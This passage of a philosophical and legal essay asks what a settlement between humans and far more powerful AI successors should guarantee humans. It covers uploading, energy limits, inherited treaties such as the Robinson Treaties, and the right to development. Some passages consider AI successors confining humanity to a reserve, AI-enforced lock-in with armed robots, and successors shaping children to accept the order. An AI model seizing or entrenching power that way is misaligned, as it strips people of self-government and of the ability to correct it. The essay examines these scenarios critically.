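In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a man's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. The man cannot be identical to both, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. Yet his relation to each contains everything people care about in ordinary survival. Parfit concluded that people should care about psychological connection, which comes in degrees, rather than identity.

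Parfit's view suggests that radical enhancement could be a greater threat to a person than uploading. A faithful upload would begin with all of the original's memories and plans. But suppose a woman keeps her body, enhances her mind, and retains 99% of her memories, plans and traits each year. After 69 years she would have half of the original ones, and after 500 years less than 1%. She would be the same animal, with an unbroken psychological chain, but little of the original person would be left.

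No experiment could settle the matter, because an upload would remember being the original whether or not the original had survived. This is a problem for successors who defend a small reserve by saying that anyone who feels cramped can upload. People who agree with Olson would regard that as an offer of death, even though those who agree with Locke would see it as a longer life.

### How close brain emulation is

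The largest nervous system that researchers have fully mapped, down to individual connections, is a male fruit fly's. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) announced the map in September, and Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that it contains 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about half a million times as many. The largest human sample mapped in similar detail is a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

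Simulations have been much larger than the maps. Researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips (GPUs). The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the researchers estimated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the connections a real one has.

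The best fly models have far fewer neurons but realistic wiring. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a 139,255-neuron model of a fly's brain controlling a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated fly cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections. A human upload with the same defect could not learn anything new.

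A perfect wiring map of a human brain would not be enough to upload it. Engineers would also need to know how strongly each connection acts, how learning changes it, and how hormones and other chemicals affect the whole brain. Recordings from living brains would help, but no method has captured 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will probably never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain individually. Engineers would have to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, and nobody yet knows how much detail that would take.

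The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for small animals today. It would have to fall to one cent per neuron for a human map to cost $1 billion. Extrapolating from current equipment prices, Schons estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion, but also suggests that the first human emulation might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. These estimates are inconsistent, since the emulation would need the map. Schons presents the second as optimistic and thinks its date could be 20 to 50 years too early.

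Muir (2026) suggests in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that scientists could re-create a small animal's brain function within several years and perhaps emulate a human brain in our lifetime. Stanford plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from data that scientists will collect over five years, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

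The first human emulations would probably not let anyone become a successor. Schons expects them to combine data from many brains and represent no particular person, and considers transferring an individual's whole identity much more speculative. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. Uploaded humans might therefore run on the same hardware as the successors but have little of their power.

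### What a fixed energy budget could support

Suppose the technology works, and a reserve fixes human energy use at today's 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. If N uploads each run at s times human speed, and power rises in proportion to speed, then:

N × s × p = 1.9 × 10¹³ watts

Here p is the power one upload needs to run at human speed. A brain uses about 20 watts. Schons estimates that even a simple human emulation would need 20,000 GPUs, which together would perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second. If each GPU uses 1,000 watts, including cooling, p is 20 million watts, or a million times what a brain uses.

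Nobody knows whether that much computing would be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues quote estimates for a human brain that run from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. The table shows Schons's figure scaled to both ends of this range, along with a figure for a computer as efficient as a brain.

| What one upload needs | Power per upload | Uploads that today's human energy use could run |
|---|---|---|
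| 10¹⁵ operations a second on current chips | 2,000 W | 9.5 billion |
| 10¹⁹ operations a second on current chips | 20 million W | 950,000 |
| 10³⁰ operations a second on current chips | 2 × 10¹⁸ W | None |
| A computer as efficient as a brain | 20 W | 950 billion |

At the highest estimate, a single upload would need about 12 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. At Schons's figure, the reserve could support uploads of only about one in 8,700 people alive today. But if engineers matched the brain's efficiency, it could support 115 times today's population, or today's population running 115 times as fast, so that everyone experienced 9,200 years in 80 calendar years. The physical minimum energy for computing is even lower than what the brain uses.

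A fixed energy budget would therefore limit uploads much less than it would limit people with bodies. But uploads would fill the extra room in about 240 years if their number grew by 2% a year, or after seven doublings if they copied themselves. A reserve that banned enhancement would prevent people from uploading, even though doing so would take no additional energy from the successors.

### If enhanced humans benefit as much as the successors

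Enhancement would also weaken the opportunity-cost argument for a reserve. If humans hold a fraction h of all resources, and a and b are the well-being that humans and successors get from each unit, total well-being falls short of its maximum by:

h × (1 − a/b)

If humans have a 1% share, the loss is 0.999% when they are a thousandth as efficient as their successors, and 0.2% when they are four-fifths as efficient. If enhancement made humans equally efficient, there would be no loss, and the total view would give no reason to prefer either group. If some enhanced humans became super-beneficiaries, more efficient than the successors, the argument would favour giving those humans more.

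Humans might be able to catch up completely with minds designed from scratch only by giving up much of what makes them human. Shulman and Bostrom note that making an existing human much happier could take more resources than designing a happy mind. Radical changes could also destroy the person's identity or other parts of human nature that we value. An upload that still grieved, got bored and needed rest would be less efficient than a mind built without those limits, so a strict total view would still favour the successors.

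Still, successors who banned enhancement could not fairly use human inefficiency to justify a small human share, because their ban would be part of the cause.

### Agar's case for staying human

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks people have good reason not to close the gap. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues against radical enhancement, which would take people's abilities far beyond what is now humanly possible. He holds that some experiences and ways of living are valuable for members of one species but not another. Radically enhanced people might no longer belong to our species. Their lives could be excellent by their own standards, but they would have given up what is good for humans in exchange for what is good for a different kind of being.

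Suppose a mother uploads and runs at 115 times human speed, while her son keeps his body. When he takes five seconds to answer a question, she waits almost ten minutes. She could slow down to talk to him, but every hour they spent together would take up nearly five days she could have lived at full speed. She might come to prefer the company of other uploads and be quite happy. Agar argues that this happiness gives her little reason to upload now, while she still cares about being close to her son.

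Agar also thinks uploading is a bad bet. If computers cannot be conscious, anyone who uploads dies. If they can be, uploading may be only slightly better than the other treatments available by then.

One objection to Agar's reasoning is that a child could use it to refuse to grow up, because adults do not enjoy children's games. Bostrom argues that becoming posthuman could be good for people even by their present standards, since they already value having more health, understanding and love than is now possible. Agar can reply that growing up is part of a human life, while radical enhancement may end one. His argument gives people a good reason to refuse enhancement, but it doesn't justify stopping others who have different values.

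Bostrom and Shulman suggest two principles for deciding how much digital minds matter. Under substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or chips. Under ontogeny non-discrimination, how they came into existence makes no difference either. A faithful, conscious upload would therefore matter as much as a human with a body.

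Two philosophers' views suggest possible exceptions. Mary Anne Warren held that relationships can raise a being's moral status, as they do for pets and babies. Shelly Kagan gives extra status to severely disabled humans because they could so easily have had typical human abilities.

Agar could accept both principles. He is asking what humans have reason to become, and an upload could have full moral status even if nobody had a good reason to become one. The principles also don't determine who belongs to a group. A Kenyan and a Norwegian have equal moral status, but only the Norwegian can vote in Norway's parliamentary elections. Bostrom and Shulman accept that family ties, promises and the risks of mass copying can justify treating beings of equal status differently.

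Under the ontogeny principle, an AI successor with the same functions and experience as an upload would have the same moral status, so humans could not justify including the upload in their share by saying it mattered more. They would need a reason more like inheritance, where a daughter has a claim to her parent's estate that an equally deserving stranger does not.

### Descent, bodily form or self-identification

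A settlement could count someone as human based on their descent, their bodily form, or whether they consider themselves human. The table applies each rule to some difficult cases.

| Case | Descent from a human | Human body | Self-identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with an enhanced memory | Included | Included | Their choice |
| Upload of a living person | Included | Excluded | Their choice |
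| A thousand copies of one upload | Included | Excluded | Their choice |
| AI trained on a person's diary | Disputed | Excluded | Included if it claims to be human |
| AI successor that wants a share | Disputed | Excluded | Included if it claims to be human |

A rule based on bodily form would be the easiest to check at first, and it would prevent a population explosion of uploads. But it would need a cut-off at some point during Dave's 100 months of surgery. If people lost their share once half of their brain was artificial, a patient with dementia might have to choose between getting treatment and keeping their share. The rule would also make a fixed reserve as confining as possible, because it would exclude everyone who could live on 20 watts.

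Self-identification would respect people's own views about whether they had survived, but it would be easy to abuse when membership was very valuable. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would recall the memory or report that it was missing, but pure self-identification would not allow anyone to test for this difference.

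Defining humans by descent would keep families together, since parents who uploaded would belong to the same group as children who did not. But "descent" can be interpreted too broadly. AI systems learn from human writing, and some people already call them humanity's children. If that counted as descent, the AI successors would be human and the human share would be everything, which would end the dispute without giving the farmer's grandchildren anything.

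A narrower version of descent seems best, one that includes people born to humans and faithful uploads of those people. Each original and all their copies would share one allotment, so nobody would have to decide whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one, a question Shulman and Bostrom leave open. Someone with 2,300 watts could make 114 copies and still give the first upload and each copy 20 watts. Children designed by uploads would need separate limits, because parents could otherwise create them as quickly as copies.

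The parties would also have to agree on who applies the rule. If the human share depended on how many counted as human, the successors would gain by excluding people and humans would gain by including as many as possible. If the share were a fixed amount or a fixed fraction of the total, the successors would have much less reason to care who counted, and humans could decide most cases among themselves.

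### What people who refuse are owed

People who refuse enhancement would then have to worry about other humans as well as the successors. Once the population passed 190 billion, an equal share of today's energy use would be less than the 100 watts a human body needs. People with bodies would therefore need a guaranteed minimum of food, land and energy that did not shrink as uploads multiplied.

People with bodies would need political protection too. If 950 billion uploads and a billion people with bodies each had one vote, the uploads could win every election. Bostrom and Shulman say that once minds can be mass-produced, societies must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of minds. People with bodies could keep control of their own towns, courts and schools, and have a veto over changes to their guaranteed minimum. They would also need enough time to take part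 in decisions. If uploads ran 115 times as fast, a debate that lasted a year for them would take about three days for people with bodies.

It is less clear that people who refuse enhancement are owed equality with those who accept it. Someone who is slower because they turned down a safe treatment has a weaker complaint than someone who never had the chance to take it. But this holds only if refusal is a real choice. If uploading were the only way to earn a living or stay safe from violence, people would upload under pressure, and those who believed it would kill them would have no acceptable option.

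People with bodies also have the strongest complaint against a static reserve. At today's average energy use, a billion of them would need only about 12% of the fixed energy budget. But if their living standards rose until each used ten times as much energy, they would need more than the entire budget, even with every upload switched off. The successors therefore could not justify the size of a reserve by the number of uploads it would support.

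The children of people who refused enhancement might want something different from their parents. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because he thought the court should have considered what the children wanted. A child who missed high school could still study later, but if enhancement worked only when it began in early childhood, parents who refused it for a child would be making a decision the child could never reverse.

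## Can the living bind their descendants to a permanent settlement?

Parents who refuse enhancement for a child decide for one person, but if today's humans accepted a static reserve, they would decide for everyone born after them, perhaps for billions of years. Some of those later people would surely ask why a promise made long before they were born should keep them on one planet.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

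Thomas Jefferson asked whether "one generation of men has a right to bind another" in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), and answered that it does not. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Someone who holds an orchard in usufruct may eat the fruit but may not cut down the trees. If people could leave their debts on the land when they died, they could use up the harvests of several later generations, and the land would in effect belong to the dead.

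Jefferson then worked out how long a commitment could last. People are born and die every day, so he let a commitment expire once most of the adults alive when it began had died. In the French mortality tables he used, a society with 23,994 births a year has 348,417 people over 21, half of whom will be dead in 18 years and 8 months. Jefferson rounded this up to 19 years and applied it to debts, laws and constitutions.

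How long a settlement binds people depends on how long they live. If everyone lived to exactly 80 and ages were evenly spread, half the adults alive at the start would be dead after about 30 years. If everyone lived to 1,000, it would take about 490 years, and if nobody died, the settlement would never expire. The AI successors might not die. On Jefferson's reasoning, a settlement could then bind them long after it stopped binding humans, because the successors who agreed to it would still be there after the humans who agreed had died.

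According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, James Madison objected that the improvements made by the dead are a debt on the living who benefit from them. If humans accepted a reserve to end a war they were losing, every later human would benefit from the peace. But debtors can usually find out how much they owe and pay it off. The inhabitants of a reserve would be bound by the settlement forever, in return for a peace that the successors could have offered at almost no loss to themselves.

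### Burke, Paine and the ropes of Ulysses

Edmund Burke defended inherited commitments in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He pointed out that the English Parliament had pledged itself and its posterity forever to the monarchy it settled in 1689, and he described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Thomas Paine answered in *Rights of Man* (1791) that governing from beyond the grave was "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". Paine accepted that old laws can bind people, but only because the living can repeal them and choose not to.

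Jefferson had already rejected that compromise. He thought a law that lapses by itself was safer, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can all stop a majority from repealing a law it dislikes. In a static reserve, humans could not repeal the limit even if they all wanted to, so its survival would not show their consent even by Paine's reasoning. Burke's partnership between generations also gives the reserve's defenders little support, because founders who count the unborn as partners have a reason not to give away those partners' prospects.

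The modern defence of binding commitments begins with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Jon Elster made the story famous among political theorists in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In "Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy" (1988), Stephen Holmes argued that constitutional limits can also let people do things they otherwise couldn't, much as rules of grammar make conversation possible. For example, a guarantee of free elections stops today's majority from taking the vote away from tomorrow's.

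A permanent ban on attacking the successors could pass Holmes's test, since one reckless government might get everybody killed. A permanent ceiling on growth would fail it, because it would take a decision away from later majorities without protecting their ability to make others. Ulysses, too, was bound only until his ship had passed the Sirens. Elster later became more sceptical, and stressed in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions often want to bind others more than themselves.

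### Descendants who owe their existence to the settlement

A settlement this large would affect where people lived, whom they met and when they had children. A couple who conceive a month later have a different child. After a few centuries, probably nobody in the reserve would have been born without the settlement. If their lives are worth living, it is hard for them to say it made them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. One of his examples is a community that uses up its resources and lowers the quality of life for people a few centuries later.

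One reply appeals to rights. In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child would not exist without the contract, but it still has a right to be free. Parfit objected that people who are glad to be alive might waive such a right. But some might not, and nobody else can waive it for them. The argument is harder to make for humans in a reserve, because a right to settle other stars is far more disputed than a right not to be a slave.

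Another reply is that the non-identity problem rules out complaints against the founders but not against the successors who later enforce the limit. Suppose a 30-year-old woman leaves the reserve in a spacecraft in the year 2400, and the successors turn her back. The founding may have caused her to be born, but she would exist whether or not they stopped her that day, so stopping her makes her worse off. The successors could answer that they are only keeping an agreement, but she never made it.

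Parfit's own solution was that, if the same number of people will live in either outcome, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. A founder can therefore have a reason to refuse a reserve even if it would wrong nobody. But someone who judges outcomes impersonally must also count the successors' well-being, which brings back the argument from opportunity cost. The complaint about enforcement does not have this problem, so of these replies it is the most useful to people who want the limit lifted.

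### The Robinson Treaties

Canada has tried a permanent settlement that allowed for growth. In 1850 the Anishinaabe of Lake Huron and Lake Superior ceded vast territories to the Crown but kept reserves and hunting and fishing rights. In return, the Crown promised £600 a year forever to the Lake Huron Anishinaabe and £500 to those of Lake Superior, or about $1.70 and $1.60 per person. The governments of Canada and Ontario now bear the Crown's obligations.

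The treaties had an unusual "Augmentation Clause". The Crown would increase the payments "from time to time" if the land produced enough for it to do so "without incurring loss". The clause capped payments at £1, or about $4, per person, unless the Crown chose to pay more. The Crown raised them to $4 in 1875 and has not raised them since, while mining, forestry and hydroelectric power brought in large revenues. At 2% annual inflation, $4 would lose about 95% of its purchasing power between 1875 and 2024.

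The Lake Superior First Nations sued in 2001 and the Lake Huron First Nations in 2014. In *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously found that the Crown had broken the treaties. The court treated $4 as a "soft cap". Up to that amount, the Crown had to increase the payment when it could afford to. Above it, the Crown could choose whether to pay more and how much, but it had to consider the question regularly and decide honourably. Courts could review what it did.

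The court relied on the "honour of the Crown", a constitutional principle that those who act for the sovereign must behave honourably. It held that treaty rights are "not frozen at the date of signature" and that Ontario's time limits for lawsuits did not apply. But it declined to treat the Crown as a trustee with a duty to put the Anishinaabe first, because the Crown also had to consider everyone else's needs. The treaties did not entitle the First Nations to a fixed percentage of the revenue.

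The court gave the Crown six months to negotiate with the Lake Superior First Nations about past losses or, if the talks failed, to set a sum that judges could review. It did so because a declaration of rights alone would have left the Anishinaabe relying on the Crown, which had ignored them for almost 150 years. The Lake Huron First Nations had already settled for 10 billion Canadian dollars. Those on Lake Superior had claimed $126 billion, according to Fasken's *Restoule Decision Finds the Crown Breached Its Promise* (2024).

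The talks failed. The two governments offered $3 billion between them, the First Nations asked for about $35.7 billion, and in January 2025 the Crown set the figure at $3.6 billion. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026) describes how Canada and Ontario reached that total by different routes:

| Step | Canada | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Net revenue from the land since 1850, with interest | $11.2 billion | $2.7 billion |
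| Part owed to the First Nations | 27%, or $3 billion | 100%, or $2.7 billion |
| Additions for need, taxes, the breach and goodwill | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Total | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion |

Justice Hennessy, who reviewed the sum, called the match an "unexplained coincidence" but upheld the result in February 2026 as within the range of honourable outcomes. The First Nations' estimate of the revenue depended heavily on the interest rate, coming to about $11.2 billion at 5.3% a year and about $56.9 billion at 7.2%. Ontario had argued at trial that it had lost $4.2 billion on the land overall, before revising that to a gain of $2.7 billion.

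Netmizaaggamig Nishnaabeg (2026), one of the twelve Lake Superior First Nations, told its members that their 7.38% share was secure and that lawyers would review the ruling. That share comes to about $266 million. The ruling covers only the past and left the two governments to work out who will pay future increases. The Lake Huron settlement also covers only past losses. Future payments there remained to be negotiated or decided in court, according to Law360 Canada's *SCC’s 9-0 judgment on interpreting historic treaties a big win*.

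### Where the likeness to a human reserve fails

The Anishinaabe won because the Crown had promised increases. The inhabitants of a static reserve would have no such promise. They would also have a weaker claim to a share of the successors' wealth, because the Anishinaabe had given up land they lived on, while humans would mostly be giving up galaxies they had never reached. Humans would have a better claim to a share of what the successors made from the Moon or Mars if humans were already using those places when they signed.

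A reserve could be safer than the treaties in one respect. Inflation reduces what a fixed payment in dollars can buy, but a guaranteed supply of energy would do the same work in 2150 as in 2026, even as it became a smaller part of the total.

The most important difference is that the Anishinaabe could go to court. The Crown obeys its own judges, who do not answer to the ministers they rule against, and ministers also have to face voters. Humans would need a court that the successors obeyed even when it ruled against them. Bankes, in *Restoule*, quotes the court's account of an old image for the alliance, a ship chained to a tree, in which a partner in need only has to "tug on the rope". The Anishinaabe pressed the Crown for about 150 years before a court made it respond.

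### What could make a new settlement last

Many old settlements decayed because the people who made them died, their heirs wanted other things, and officials forgot or ignored the terms. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that AI could remove all these causes. The result could be lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can change in practice.

A world government that wanted to preserve a constitution could train an AI system whose goal is to enforce it, and give the system authority over armed robots and police. The government could store copies in several places in case one was destroyed. As the working copies learned and changed, it could reload the original to check that they still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what they meant. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty in the same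 way if each could verify what the other's military AI systems would do.

Rulers who did not age could also keep their power indefinitely. They might design later generations to approve of the existing order. If the successors shaped human children to be happy in a reserve, even a unanimous vote by those children for the reserve would be no evidence that it was good for them. The first division of territory in space might also be permanent, because whoever first held a star system could keep it if it were much easier to defend than to conquer.

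A settlement would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers who are secure for ten years use them to become secure for the next twenty, and then for forty. Suppose the chance of collapse is 10% in the first ten years, 5% in the next twenty, 2.5% in the next forty, and so on. The chance that the settlement lasts forever is then:

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 81%

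A settlement with a constant 1% chance of collapsing each year would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. A human reserve could become permanent even if its founders saw it as temporary.

Bostrom and Shulman call AI systems that enforce agreements "treaty bots". One enforcing the Robinson Treaties could have calculated the Crown's revenue every year and increased the payments without waiting for a lawsuit. But both parties would have to trust the bot, even if they distrusted each other. They could build it together, but that would fail if one could hide a flaw that the other could not find. Or the less capable party could build it and the more capable one could inspect it, but that would fail if the less capable party could not build a good enough bot.

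Humans facing far more intelligent successors could fail in both ways. They would have a better chance if they built the treaty bot while the two sides were still close in ability, or gave it a simple job such as measuring and publishing each side's energy use. Even a perfect treaty bot would enforce unfair terms as reliably as fair ones. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many specific permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the desire to reverse them.

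### Agreements that can change

Nearly all the designs that avoid permanence have been tried in some form. They differ most in what happens when the two sides cannot agree.

| Design | How the limit changes | If the sides cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | It ends on a fixed day | The limit lapses, perhaps along with humans' protection |
| Review conference | The parties meet at fixed intervals | The old limit continues |
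| Growth clause | A formula raises it as the total grows | The formula still applies |
| Interim agreement | A later treaty replaces it | Depends on what the first agreement provides |

Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions come with a date by which people must reauthorise them, for example after 20 years. The term could also be set in "subjective" time, so that a law ended after computers had done a certain amount of work. That would be risky for humans, because if the successors thought a thousand times as fast, they would get through 20 years of their own time in about a week. Humans would need a minimum term in calendar years.

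The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how members can remove a treaty's expiry date. It came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons could still complain at the treaty's five-yearly review conferences that the nuclear powers had not disarmed, but they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

A growth clause does not depend on anyone's willingness to meet. Suppose the amount humans hold rises by half each time the total doubles. If they start with 10 units out of 1,000 and the total grows a thousandfold, which is about ten doublings, they will have 10 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 577 units. That is about 58 times what they would have if their amount were fixed, though their percentage of the total falls from 1% to about 0.06%.

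The Robinson Treaties suggest how to write such a clause. The words "from time to time" set no date, so the Crown could put off the question for generations. Ontario's public accounts did not list revenue from the treaty lands separately, so economists had to reconstruct it from province-wide figures. A better clause would specify a formula, a date, an independent body to keep the accounts and an interest rate for late payments.

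Making an agreement temporary can also help the parties reach one at all. Forethought gives the example of Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations on permanent agreements opened after five years, and the results came into force four years after that. Forethought thinks temporary commitments make particular sense for questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as how to use the resources of space.

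### Would renegotiation expose humans?

Humans might do worse at every review, because the successors would have grown stronger since the last one. Waiting partly helped some of Intelsat's other members, who were building up their own space industries while the interim agreements ran, but it would not help people in a reserve. If the whole settlement came up for renewal after the successors' resources had grown a thousandfold, the successors could offer humans half of what they had before, and humans would have little power to refuse. A permanent settlement would at least protect humans from that.

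Humans need permanence only for the terms that protect them. The AI successors' promises not to attack or shrink the human reserve could last forever, while the ceiling on human growth expired every 20 years. At each expiry, reviewers could raise the human share but not lower it. If they could not agree, a growth clause would raise it automatically, so the successors could not gain by refusing to negotiate.

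The successors might call this one-sided and offer humans a smaller starting share in return. Humans could often accept safely. If they began with 5 units instead of 10 and their share grew by half with each doubling of the total, they would have more than 10 after the second doubling. Starting small would be dangerous only if it left too little to live on, or if the successors stopped honouring the clause.

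Successors who broke their promises whenever it suited them could break a permanent settlement as easily as a temporary one, so no wording would help against them. The risk from renegotiation comes from successors who keep the letter of an agreement but exploit every opening it gives them. It makes sense to give such successors very few openings, so the protections should not be up for review at all.

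Humans might also need one permanent limit on themselves, a rule against selling land that their descendants would need. Jefferson imagined the French of Louis XV's time borrowing from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", with no interest due for 19 years and 12.5% a year forever after. The successors could similarly offer one generation of humans extraordinary luxury in exchange for land that their grandchildren would need. A rule against such sales would bind later generations, but it would also protect each of them from the one before.

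## What the right to development in international law entitles a people to

Without a promise like the one the Crown made to the Anishinaabe, humans in a static reserve would need a right to advance that did not depend on one. International law contains such a right, the right to development, though governments still disagree about what it requires.

### Who holds the right and who owes the duty

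The Senegalese jurist Kéba M'baye proposed a right to development in 1972, when many former colonies had won political independence but remained poor. African states included it in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights in 1981. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986) defines development as a process that "aims at the constant improvement of the well-being of the entire population". People must also be able to take an active part in this process and receive a fair share of its benefits.

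The right belongs to "every human person and all peoples". States have the main duty to create conditions in which their own populations can develop. They also have a duty to cooperate with each other, which poorer countries have used to argue for changes in the world economy. In *Declaration on the Right to Development*, a UN introduction to the text, Subedi explains that the Declaration is not legally binding and leaves governments to work out what they have to do.

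The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development by 146 votes to one, with eight abstentions. The United States voted against it, and the abstainers included West Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. In *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development*, Mussi (2026) writes that richer states held during the drafting that all human rights belong to individuals, while poorer states saw development as a right of whole peoples. The final wording was a compromise. The two groups have also disagreed about whether the right obliges rich countries to give more aid.

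The UN Human Rights Council began work on a binding treaty in 2019. Akram (2023) submitted the finished text, *Draft international covenant on the right to development*, to the Council, which passed it on to the General Assembly. Third World Network reports that in November 2024 an Assembly committee approved a resolution taking note of this step by 129 votes to 25, with 30 abstentions. That is 70% support, compared with 94% for the 1986 Declaration. Global Policy Forum quotes a sceptical delegation that saw no need for a treaty and objected to "unclear concepts" and to an implied ranking of some rights above others.

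Progress since then has been slow. *Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025), an account of a UN expert meeting by the Geneva organisation GCHRAGD, records that governments were negotiating the draft in New York. The same experts discussed it chapter by chapter at a session that the United Nations (2026) dates to April. In June 2026, Mussi thought the UN was closer than ever to adopting a treaty, but the text was still a draft, and no such treaty was in force at the end of the year. Mussi finds the draft spells out states' duties more fully than the Declaration does but keeps much of the Declaration's abstract language.

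### The Endorois and the game reserve

The African Charter already binds the states that have joined it, and its Article 22 gives all peoples a right to economic, social and cultural development. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights made the best-known ruling on that article in *Centre for Minority Rights Development (Kenya) and Minority Rights Group International* (2009). The case concerned the Endorois, a community of about 60,000 people who had herded cattle around Lake Bogoria in Kenya for centuries.

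In 1973, the Kenyan government turned the Endorois' land into a game reserve. According to the complaint, officials promised 400 families fertile plots and promised the community a quarter of the tourist revenue and 85% of the new jobs. By 1986, only 170 of the families had received any money. The Endorois had to move to drier land and lost access to the salt licks that kept their cattle healthy. Elders commonly reported losing more than half their animals. The Kenyan High Court dismissed the community's case in 2002, and the Endorois took it to the African Commission the following year.

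Kenya replied that communities in a democracy should contribute to the well-being of society and not care selfishly for themselves. This resembles the argument from opportunity cost, with the rest of Kenya in place of the successors. Kenya also pointed out that the Endorois had elected councillors, and that income from the reserve had paid for schools, wells and roads.

The African Commission accepted that the income had paid for useful projects but still found that Kenya had violated Article 22. It held that development is both a means and an end, so the right has a procedural and a substantive part, and a state that fails either violates the right. The complainants had proposed, based on the work of the economist Arjun Sengupta, that development must be equitable, non-discriminatory, participatory, accountable and transparent. The Commission took note of these criteria and put particular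 weight on choice. It cited Sengupta's example that a state does not provide development merely by building homes, because people must also be able to choose where to live.

Kenya failed the procedural part of the right to development because officials presented the reserve as already decided. The Endorois's representatives could not read the documents, and many families did not understand that they would never be allowed back. The Commission held that Kenya needed the community's free, prior and informed consent for any project with a major impact on Endorois territory.

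On substance, the Endorois had lost pasture, clean water and a share in the reserve's profits. The Commission held that food aid could not make up for this, because "the capabilities and choices of the Endorois must improve". It used the language of the capability approach to reject a policy of merely keeping people alive.

### What Kenya did about the ruling

The Commission recommended seven remedies. ESCR-Net's *Push for Implementation of Endorois Decision* (2024), a letter from a network of human rights groups to Kenya's attorney general, reviews their implementation 14 years later. The table draws mainly on that letter.

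| Remedy | Result by early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Recognise Endorois ownership and return the land | No progress |
| Give unrestricted access to the lake for grazing and rites | No real progress |
| Pay adequate compensation | A share of the reserve's revenue for local projects, with no clear rules |
| Pay royalties and provide jobs | One royalty payment, and most jobs went to outsiders |
| Register the Endorois's representative body | Done |
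| Discuss the remedies with the community | A task force visited once and published no report |
| Report to the Commission within three months | Not done |

ESCR-Net was campaigning for the Endorois, but others give a similar account. WITNESS's *Report on the Impact of Non-Implementation of the African Commission’s Endorois Decision* (2022) also found that registration was the only remedy Kenya had fully carried out, and called its steps on royalties and access to the lake tokenistic. Some Endorois were walking up to 24 kilometres for water. ESCR-Net's *Implementing the ACHPR’s ruling on the Endorois case* adds that the task force had no Endorois members and no duty to consult the community. According to ISHR, a human rights organisation, a senior official of Kenya's own human rights commission blamed a lack of political will and funding.

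A binding judgment has not worked much better so far. In 2017, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Kenya violated Article 22 and several other articles in its treatment of the Ogiek, a forest people of about 52,000. Claridge (2026), in *From declaratory justice to enforceable authority*, describes what followed. In 2022, the court ordered Kenya to pay 157.85 million shillings, about $23 per person, and to return the Ogiek's ancestral land within two years. At a hearing in June 2025, Kenya argued that states can take 8 to 11 years to comply with such judgments.

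In December 2025, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Kenya had paid none of the compensation and had not finished transferring the land. The court ordered immediate payment and gave Kenya six months to produce a detailed plan. Sayagie reports in *Treasury opens public participation on Sh157.85m Ogiek compensation fund* that in November 2026 Kenya's Treasury was still seeking public comment on rules for the fund that would hold the money. Claridge, who has advised the Ogiek since 2009, considers the court's decision to supervise compliance a breakthrough, but thinks enforcement still depends on political will.

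### Donnelly's objection and Sengupta's reply

The political scientist Jack Donnelly argued in "In Search of the Unicorn" (1985) that the right to development was imaginary. He objected that nobody could say clearly who held the right, what it was a right to, or who had to provide it. Individuals, peoples and states could all claim to hold it. If a state held it, its government could use it to excuse violating citizens' rights in the name of growth. And if development meant enjoying all the other human rights, a separate right to it would add nothing.

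Sengupta, whom the UN appointed as its independent expert on the subject, replied to objections of this kind by treating development as a process whose results people can measure. He wrote the right as a list of quantities:

R = (g, R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ)

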